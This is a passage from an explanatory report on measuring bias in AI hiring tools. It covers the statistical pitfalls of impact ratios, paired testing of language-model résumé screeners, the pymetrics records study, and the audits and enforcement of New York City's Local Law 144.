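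ManpowerGroup, a recruitment company, tested shortlists instead (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*). The researchers ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs, using a model that scores how similar a résumé is to the job description. They then repeated the ranking with nine variants of the résumés, which changed combinations of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. The top ten in each ranking made the shortlist. These shortlists produced the passing ratios of 0.84 to 0.92 mentioned earlier.

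But Yashwant and colleagues' figures measure how many of the original top ten kept their places, not the ratio of selection rates. The model ranked each variant only against other résumés with the same variant, so it always selected 10 out of 100, and the true impact ratio was 1 whatever the model did. A figure of 0.84 means that eight of the 50 shortlisted candidates dropped out and eight others with the same marker replaced them. A model that deducted the same number of points from every older woman would leave the order within that variant unchanged and so score 1.00. The separate comparison of scores would reveal such a penalty, but it found average changes of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, all upwards.

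### Repeated runs and reused names

Because queries are easy to repeat, a test can produce far more answers than it has applicants. *Prestige over merit* collected 402,500 responses using 40 names, by submitting every combination of name, institution and field 50 times under each of five prompts. Repeating a query shows how consistent the model's answers are, but it adds no new names or résumés.

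Suppose an evaluator uses five names per group, each on 200 résumés, and results for the same name have a correlation of only 0.02. Each group's 1,000 applications then provide about as much information as 200 applications with 200 different names. Adding more résumés with the same five names can't raise that figure above 250. If the model selects 20% of both groups and the applications are otherwise independent, the chance that the four-fifths rule falsely flags a disparity against a given group is about 13%. Treating all 1,000 applications per group as independent would put that chance below 1%.

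With only five names per group, *AgentFairBench* could not separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names. Using more names reduces this problem. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups. An evaluator can also swap names within a group, for example Emily for Allison, to see how much the results change when group membership stays the same.

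The analysis can also allow for related answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) took 200 responses to each invented scenario and grouped them by scenario when calculating standard errors, so that it did not treat similar answers as independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of résumés for each job posting, so they resampled whole postings to calculate confidence intervals.

Repeated runs still help average out a model's randomness. *AgentFairBench* estimated how often its test would detect a shift in one group's scores half as large as the standard deviation between runs. The test would detect it 66% of the time with 24 applicants judged twice, and 97% of the time with either 50 applicants judged twice or 36 judged three times. This calculation assumes that a group's names shift every applicant's score equally. If the effect varies from one résumé to another, adding a run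 improves detection less than adding a résumé.

### Picking only the top candidate

Many tests ask a model to rank a list or choose one candidate, which keeps selection rates low and makes the ratio unstable. Suppose a model ranks eight equally good résumés, one from each of eight groups, and the evaluator counts only the top one as selected. Over 1,000 independent rankings, a model with no preference would put each group first about 125 times. But in roughly two-thirds of tests of this size, the lowest count would fall below four-fifths of the highest by chance. If the evaluator counted the top four résumés as selected, chance would almost never produce a ratio that low.

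A forced choice between two candidates can also turn a slight preference into a very low ratio. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés built from 20 originals. The versions of each original differed only in a passage about community activities and interests, which hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to choose between two candidates, the comparison with Anglo applicants gave a ratio of 0.39, which is what results if one side wins 72% of the time. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs.

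Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. It may still reflect a slight preference, which would matter to an employer that uses a model to break ties, but it is a poor guide to how the model would screen applicants one at a time. When Chen and Xiao asked for a separate decision on each applicant, most models shortlisted everyone, which gives a ratio of 1 even if a model has a slight preference. On a 100-point scale, any effect of ethnicity shared across the models was smaller than 0.13 points.

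Most models that had to choose among candidates also favoured whichever came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared this order effect with demographic effects across hiring, lending and medical decisions. Appearing first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect of any demographic group (0.049). An evaluator therefore needs to show each set of candidates in several orders, or one group may gain by appearing first more often.

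### What pairing adds

The impact ratio uses only the two groups' selection rates, so it leaves out whether changing the name changed the decision on each résumé. A matched test provides this information. For example, an evaluator can submit 100 résumés twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B, and compare the two decisions on each résumé.

| | Selected with B's name | Rejected with B's name |
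|---|---|---|
| **Selected with A's name** | 40 | 2 |
| **Rejected with A's name** | 10 | 48 |

The selection rates are 42% and 50%, so the ratio is 0.84 and the model passes. A z-test that treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated gives a p-value of about 26%. But 88 of the 100 résumés had the same result under both names and carry no information about which name the model prefers. Of the 12 that changed, 10 favoured group B. McNemar's test uses only these discordant pairs. If b pairs favour one group and c favour the other, the statistic is

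(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here it is 49/12, or 4.1, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Pairing also narrows the confidence interval for the ratio. The variance of the log ratio becomes approximately (b + c) divided by the product of the numbers selected from each group, or 12/(42 × 50). The 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.97, compared with 0.62 to 1.14 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. The model probably does favour group B, but the underlying ratio could be above or below 0.8.

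Comparing copies of the same résumé removes the variation between résumés, so it helps most when that variation makes up most of the total. In *AgentFairBench*, differences between applicants accounted for at least 77% of the variance in scores, partly because the benchmark includes strong, borderline and weak applicants by design.

In the test by Gao and colleagues, the name changed Claude Haiku 4.5's decision in only 975 of the 24,024 pairs, with 571 favouring the Black-sounding name and 404 the White-sounding one. The callback rates differed by 0.7 percentage points, and their ratio was about 0.98. The gap is only 1.5 standard deviations if the applicants are treated as two separate groups, but more than five if they are compared in pairs.

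A test this sensitive also detects differences that few people would consider large. Gao and colleagues made 27 comparisons by race or gender, and 21 were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. They did not report impact ratios, but only one of the ratios calculated from their callback rates is below 0.8, at about 0.79 for men relative to women with Claude 3 Haiku. The paired test is better for detecting an effect, but judging its size still requires the ratio or the difference in rates.

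### Sensitivity to a marker and disparity among applicants

A matched test measures how much a marker changes a model's decisions, but the resulting ratio also depends on which applicants the evaluator invents. Suppose a model always advances strong applicants, never advances weak ones, and advances borderline applicants 40% of the time with one group's names and 60% with another's. If every résumé is borderline, the ratio is 0.67 and the model fails the four-fifths rule. If a third of the résumés are strong, a third borderline and a third weak, the rates are 47% and 53%, and the same model passes with a ratio of 0.88.

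Disparities among real applicants can also arise without any marker. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, by the independent researcher Jay Barach, separates these disparities from those that a marker causes. Barach wanted to find the individual decisions that depended on protected attributes in an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to manage and screen applications. He had no access to a commercial system, so he trained a classifier on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as selection. He then re-scored 14,653 people with their sex, race and age group set to fixed baseline values, and flagged every decision that changed.

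| | Impact ratio | After reversing the flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Non-white relative to white | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The method flagged 8% of decisions. Reversing them all still left both ratios well below 0.8, because education, working hours and type of employment also differed between the groups. The result was similar for a second classifier, trained on criminal justice records, where the ratio rose only from 0.65 to 0.70.

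Most of the reversals in the census data would have hurt the person affected. Only 0.9% of decisions changed from rejection to selection, so the remaining reversals, 7.1% of decisions, must have changed from selection to rejection. Together, these changes would cut the overall selection rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach intended the baseline to represent the advantaged group, so this result is strange and suggests that at least one of the baseline values was not the favourable one.

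Removing the marker does not guarantee a high ratio either. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real pairings of candidates with jobs. They counted a candidate as selected if a model's score for that candidate was above the model's median. For nine general-purpose language models, the lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. With names removed, the gaps must have come from the rest of the résumé, but the ratios don't show how much of each gap reflected real differences in qualifications. The researchers worked for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own product had the highest ratio, 0.96.

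Conversely, a model may score applicants lower for having names associated with one group and still select that group at the highest rate, if the group's applicants are better qualified.

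## Observation of deployed hiring algorithms and published audits

Researchers can use invented applicants to test how a name changes a model's output, but they need a vendor's or employer's records to see which real applicants the model turned away. Few companies share these records. The largest set so far comes from pymetrics. Since 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish summary figures.

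### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block their findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its published results, and treats a recommendation as a selection. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Some clients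 sorted applicants into three or five bands instead, so the ratios are based on a cut-off that not every employer used.

The study counts a position as showing adverse impact only if a group's ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is at least 1.96 standard deviations. It excludes positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race.

Thirty is a low minimum. Suppose a position has 30 applicants from one group and 300 from another, and the model recommends 58% of the larger group. The gap is significant only if the ratio is below about 0.68. If the underlying ratio were 0.7, the study's definition would detect the disparity less than half the time. With ten times as many applicants in each group, it would detect it about 97% of the time.

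The next table adds the pooled results to the flag rates given earlier. The last column counts only positions that remained flagged after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio | Positions flagged | Flagged after correction | Group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
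| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, including those for smaller racial groups not shown in the table. An auditor with only the pooled figures would have found nothing to investigate. When positions are analyzed separately, the study still finds adverse impact after correction, against Black applicants at 82 positions and against Asian applicants at 47.

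Chance could explain much of the uncorrected Hispanic figure but not the Black one. If four equally large groups had the same underlying rate, each group's observed rate would be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the highest at about 6% of positions, though the ratio would not always be below 0.8. Chance could therefore account for all the flags for White applicants. The Asian figure of 8.5% is less clear by itself, but well over half of those flags remain after the correction.

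If the correction works as intended, on average no more than about 5% of the remaining flags are false, or roughly four of the 82 and two of the 47. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the z-test does not account for using the group with the highest observed rate as the reference.

Flagged positions also had unusually many applicants. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other eligible positions averaged at most about 170. For Asian applicants, the averages were about 2,450 at flagged positions and at most 800 at the others. The models for positions with more applicants may have been worse, but disparities are also easier to detect with a significance test in larger samples. Some smaller positions probably have equally large disparities that the study could not detect.

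Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if every group's recommendation rate in the flagged positions had matched the highest group's, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. These totals are probably a little high, because a position is more likely to be flagged when chance has widened the gap between groups.

Sex made much less difference. After correction, the study flagged 17 positions (1.75%) for women and one for men. Dividing the racial groups by sex lowered the average ratios, for example from 0.96 for White applicants to 0.91 for White women and 0.92 for White men. Some of that fall would occur by chance, because the groups are smaller and more numerous. Smaller groups also make significance harder to reach, so the share of positions flagged was lower for Black women (8.5%) and Black men (9.7%) than for Black applicants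 as a whole.

The lowest average ratio in any occupation was 0.65, for Black applicants to architecture and engineering jobs, but it comes from only eight positions, two of which the study flagged. The evidence is firmer for computer and mathematical jobs, where the study flagged 15 of 48 positions for Black applicants before correction and eight after it.

### When pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their study, explains the contrast using an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

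| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (White lower) | 2.9 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.64 (Black lower) | 2.8 |
| Both pooled | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both positions meet the study's definition of adverse impact, but against different groups. The pooled figures show perfect equality, but the high rate in the warehouse does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

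Such a complete reversal was rare in the pymetrics data, since the study flagged only four positions for White applicants after correction. But something did offset the disparities, because the shortfall at the 82 flagged positions equals 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants. Black applicants may have applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people, or may have done slightly better than White applicants at many positions, by margins too small to flag. Also, the pooled gap compares Black applicants with White applicants, while the shortfall compares them with the group with the highest recommendation rate at each position, which was not always White applicants.

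Pooling too much data can average a disparity away, but splitting the data too finely can make a disparity impossible to distinguish from chance. Suppose the finance applicants had applied for five separate jobs, with 20 people from each group per job, and the tool had recommended 7 Black and 11 White applicants for each. Every ratio would still be 0.64, but each gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations, so the study's definition would not flag any of the five jobs. The ratio alone would flag all five, but it would also flag many jobs where the underlying rates were equal.

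The Mantel–Haenszel method, described earlier for combining years, does not fully resolve this because it still averages across positions. In the warehouse and finance example, it also gives a ratio of exactly 1. Testing whether the gap varies between positions would work better there, because the two gaps are 20 points in opposite directions and differ by about four standard deviations.

An auditor could also get larger samples by pooling positions that share a model. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and 42 models served more than one company. This pooling would avoid mixing different models, though the applicants might still differ. Because some positions share a model, the 82 flags may represent fewer than 82 separate problems.

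Bommasani and colleagues argue that each position is the proper unit for legal purposes, because employers are supposed to assess adverse impact job by job under the Uniform Guidelines. This reading is sound for an employer, which is responsible for each job it fills. Regulators wrote no comparable guidance for a vendor whose models screen applicants for 156 employers, and the vendor's total across those employers does not correspond to a decision that any of them made.

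### The vendor's own analysis and an outside audit

Researchers from pymetrics published an analysis of the company's selection rates in 2023 and found no group difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. They pooled all applications, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. The two teams disagree about whether pooled rates are the right measure.

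An earlier audit, by Christo Wilson and colleagues in 2021, examined how pymetrics built its models. The company paid for the work, and Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the company's 2023 analysis. The outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact.

That finding is compatible with the later one, since a model that meets the threshold in testing can still fall below it with new applicants. Seven is also a small sample of the 555 models. The 2021 audit is evidence that pymetrics tried to prevent disparities, though the 2026 study suggests it did not always succeed.

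### How New York City calculates the ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

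The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the federal rule. If the tool scores people, the auditor uses scoring rates instead. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

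Using the median keeps the rates near 50%, where the ratio is fairly stable. But few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by half a standard deviation, the ratio at the median is 0.67 if the groups are equally large. With a cutoff that only the top 16% of the higher-scoring group passed, the ratio would be 0.42. Each group's share of the sample also affects the median, and therefore the ratio. With the same two score distributions, the ratio is 0.63 if the higher-scoring group makes up nine-tenths of the sample, and 0.71 if it makes up one-tenth.

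*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, allows auditors to leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage threshold is a poor safeguard against chance because the reliability of a ratio depends on the number of people. In a sample of 200, the auditor must report on a category of four people. If the tool selects half of everyone, that category's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of 50% by chance about 31% of the time. In a sample of a million, the auditor may omit a category of 19,000, even though its ratio would be accurate to within about 1.5%.

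New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It lets an employer keep using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The agency that enforces Local Law 144 has not set a standard for statistical significance either. It lets auditors use invented test data if they judge the real data insufficient for a "statistically significant bias audit", and leaves them to decide what that phrase means.

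An audit may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Combining data can conceal disparities in individual positions. If an auditor had pooled the data from the 156 employers in the pymetrics study, the lowest ratio among the four main racial groups would have been 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a separate set of ratios for each position.

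### What employers published

In the first search for these audits, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, says in its article *New Research* that job seekers have little chance of finding or using these documents.

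Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to cover it, and those that decide it does not may publish no audit. A missing audit therefore does not prove that an employer broke the law, and the published audits are a self-selected group. An employer that saw low ratios in a draft audit would have a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not cover it.

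*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, which 31 organisations had posted by November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one would do so 56% of the time. A company could accurately advertise the first kind of figure while a critic accurately cited the second for the same tools.

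All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the categories are smaller and more numerous than in comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern in which group had the low selection rate or which served as the reference. Chance in small categories would produce this lack of pattern, but so could real disparities that differed between tools.

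The smallest categories often had no ratio. Auditors frequently used the 2% exception to omit Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. In the earlier collection, a fifth of the ratios were missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Small categories also affected the denominator. The law requires auditors to divide each category's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of audits had at least one that did. Most of these audits came from a single firm, DCI Consulting Group, which used its own method of combining data. In another audit, the auditor seems to have ignored categories under 2% when choosing the reference group. That choice can be defended statistically, because if the tool happened to select all three members of a tiny category, the highest rate would be 100%, and any group with a rate below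 80% would appear to suffer adverse impact. But excluding small categories makes the audit harder to compare with others.

Two of the tools looked for cheating, so "selection" meant being flagged as a suspected cheater, which was bad for the applicant. Under the city's formula, the group flagged most often by such a tool becomes the reference group, and a low ratio means that a group is flagged less often. Gerchick and colleagues excluded these tools from their analysis of the ratios.

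About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which guarantees an underlying ratio of 1 whatever the tool does. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Even when an audit used real data, readers often could not tell which job it covered or how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted partly identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the results came from the same analysis. The 116 audits are therefore not all independent evidence.

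Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One auditor reported whether each tool "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Applicants who do not report their race

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race, and 83% of the New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Several audits lacked this information for more people than they included. The city forbids auditors to infer race from names or other clues, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it either.

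Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If x applicants did not report their race, the extreme cases are that all of them belong to one group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. The group's selection rate must then lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x),

where "selected" and "applicants" count only the group's known members.

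Suppose a tool selected 25 of a group's 50 known members, and another 50 applicants did not report their race. The group's rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If the highest rate in any other group is 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. For a category with two or three known members, even a little missing data allows almost any ratio.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. If they have the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%. For the pymetrics data, the worst-case range is too wide to be useful, because adding two million unknown applicants to about 120,000 known Black applicants gives a recommendation rate of anywhere from 3% to 97%.

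The reason data are missing matters more than the amount. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. If an employer refused, all of its positions dropped out of the study, but the ratios at other employers were unaffected. If individual applicants declined to answer, the ratio for their position could be wrong. For example, Black applicants who expected to do badly might have been more reluctant to give their race. An auditor can partly check for this by comparing the selection rates of applicants who did and did not answer, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Similar rates would be reassuring but would not rule out a bias within one group.

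Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them underestimate the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, because the study could not count applicants of unknown race or positions with too few applicants of known race. It is less clear whether the share of flagged positions is also too low, because nobody knows whether the excluded positions resemble the rest.

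Only about a third of the applicants with a recorded country were in the US, and the most common city was London, but the study applies an American standard and American racial categories to all applicants. A flag for a position in London or Mumbai may still point to a problem with the model, but it is not evidence of a breach of US law.

### The review of New York's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

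New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of Local Law 144, but few people complained. When the State Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

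The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. A low ratio would not have counted as a violation because the law does not prohibit one. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review did not cover employers that should have published an audit but did not, and those employers may be the larger problem.

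The city agency replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check annual audits and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

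The agency's approach may since have changed. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, as well as more staff and a research and analytics division. A November bulletin from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but under the present rules those audits could still pool data across jobs and report ratios for categories of only a few people.

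### Disparities without data on qualifications

Neither the pymetrics records nor the New York audits show how well applicants would have done the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and no evidence of how well the models predicted performance. A ratio of 0.7 at one position could come from a difference in base rates, a model that makes more mistakes about one group, or both.

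The way pymetrics trained its models makes this harder to resolve. The models learned to recognise people who played the games like an employer's current staff. If the employer had chosen those staff well and fairly, this similarity might be a reasonable guide to ability. If it had hired mostly from one group, the model could favour habits of play that are common in that group but irrelevant to the work. Both cases could produce the same recommendation rates, so even an exact measurement of those rates would not distinguish them.

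Bommasani and colleagues reply that their finding of adverse impact does not depend on qualifications. This is true by definition, and it matches the first step of a disparate impact case under federal law. But the finding does not support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the system "discriminated" against applicants for the flagged positions, if that means the models rejected equally qualified people. The researchers say they could not tell whether a different model would have served the employers equally well with less disparity.

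The researchers also did not see whom the employers hired. The impact ratios for hires could be higher or lower than those in the study, because recruiters might have interviewed some applicants the model did not recommend, or rejected more of the recommended applicants from one group. The recommendations are still important in themselves, because positions drew an average of 2,400 applications each and the researchers think recruiters were unlikely to look at many of the applicants the model had screened out.

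Tracking the job performance of the people hired would help in part. If recommended applicants from every group later performed equally well, a recommendation would at least have indicated the same level of performance in each group. To learn about rejected applicants too, an employer would have to hire a random sample of applicants regardless of score, as in the random fraud checks discussed earlier.
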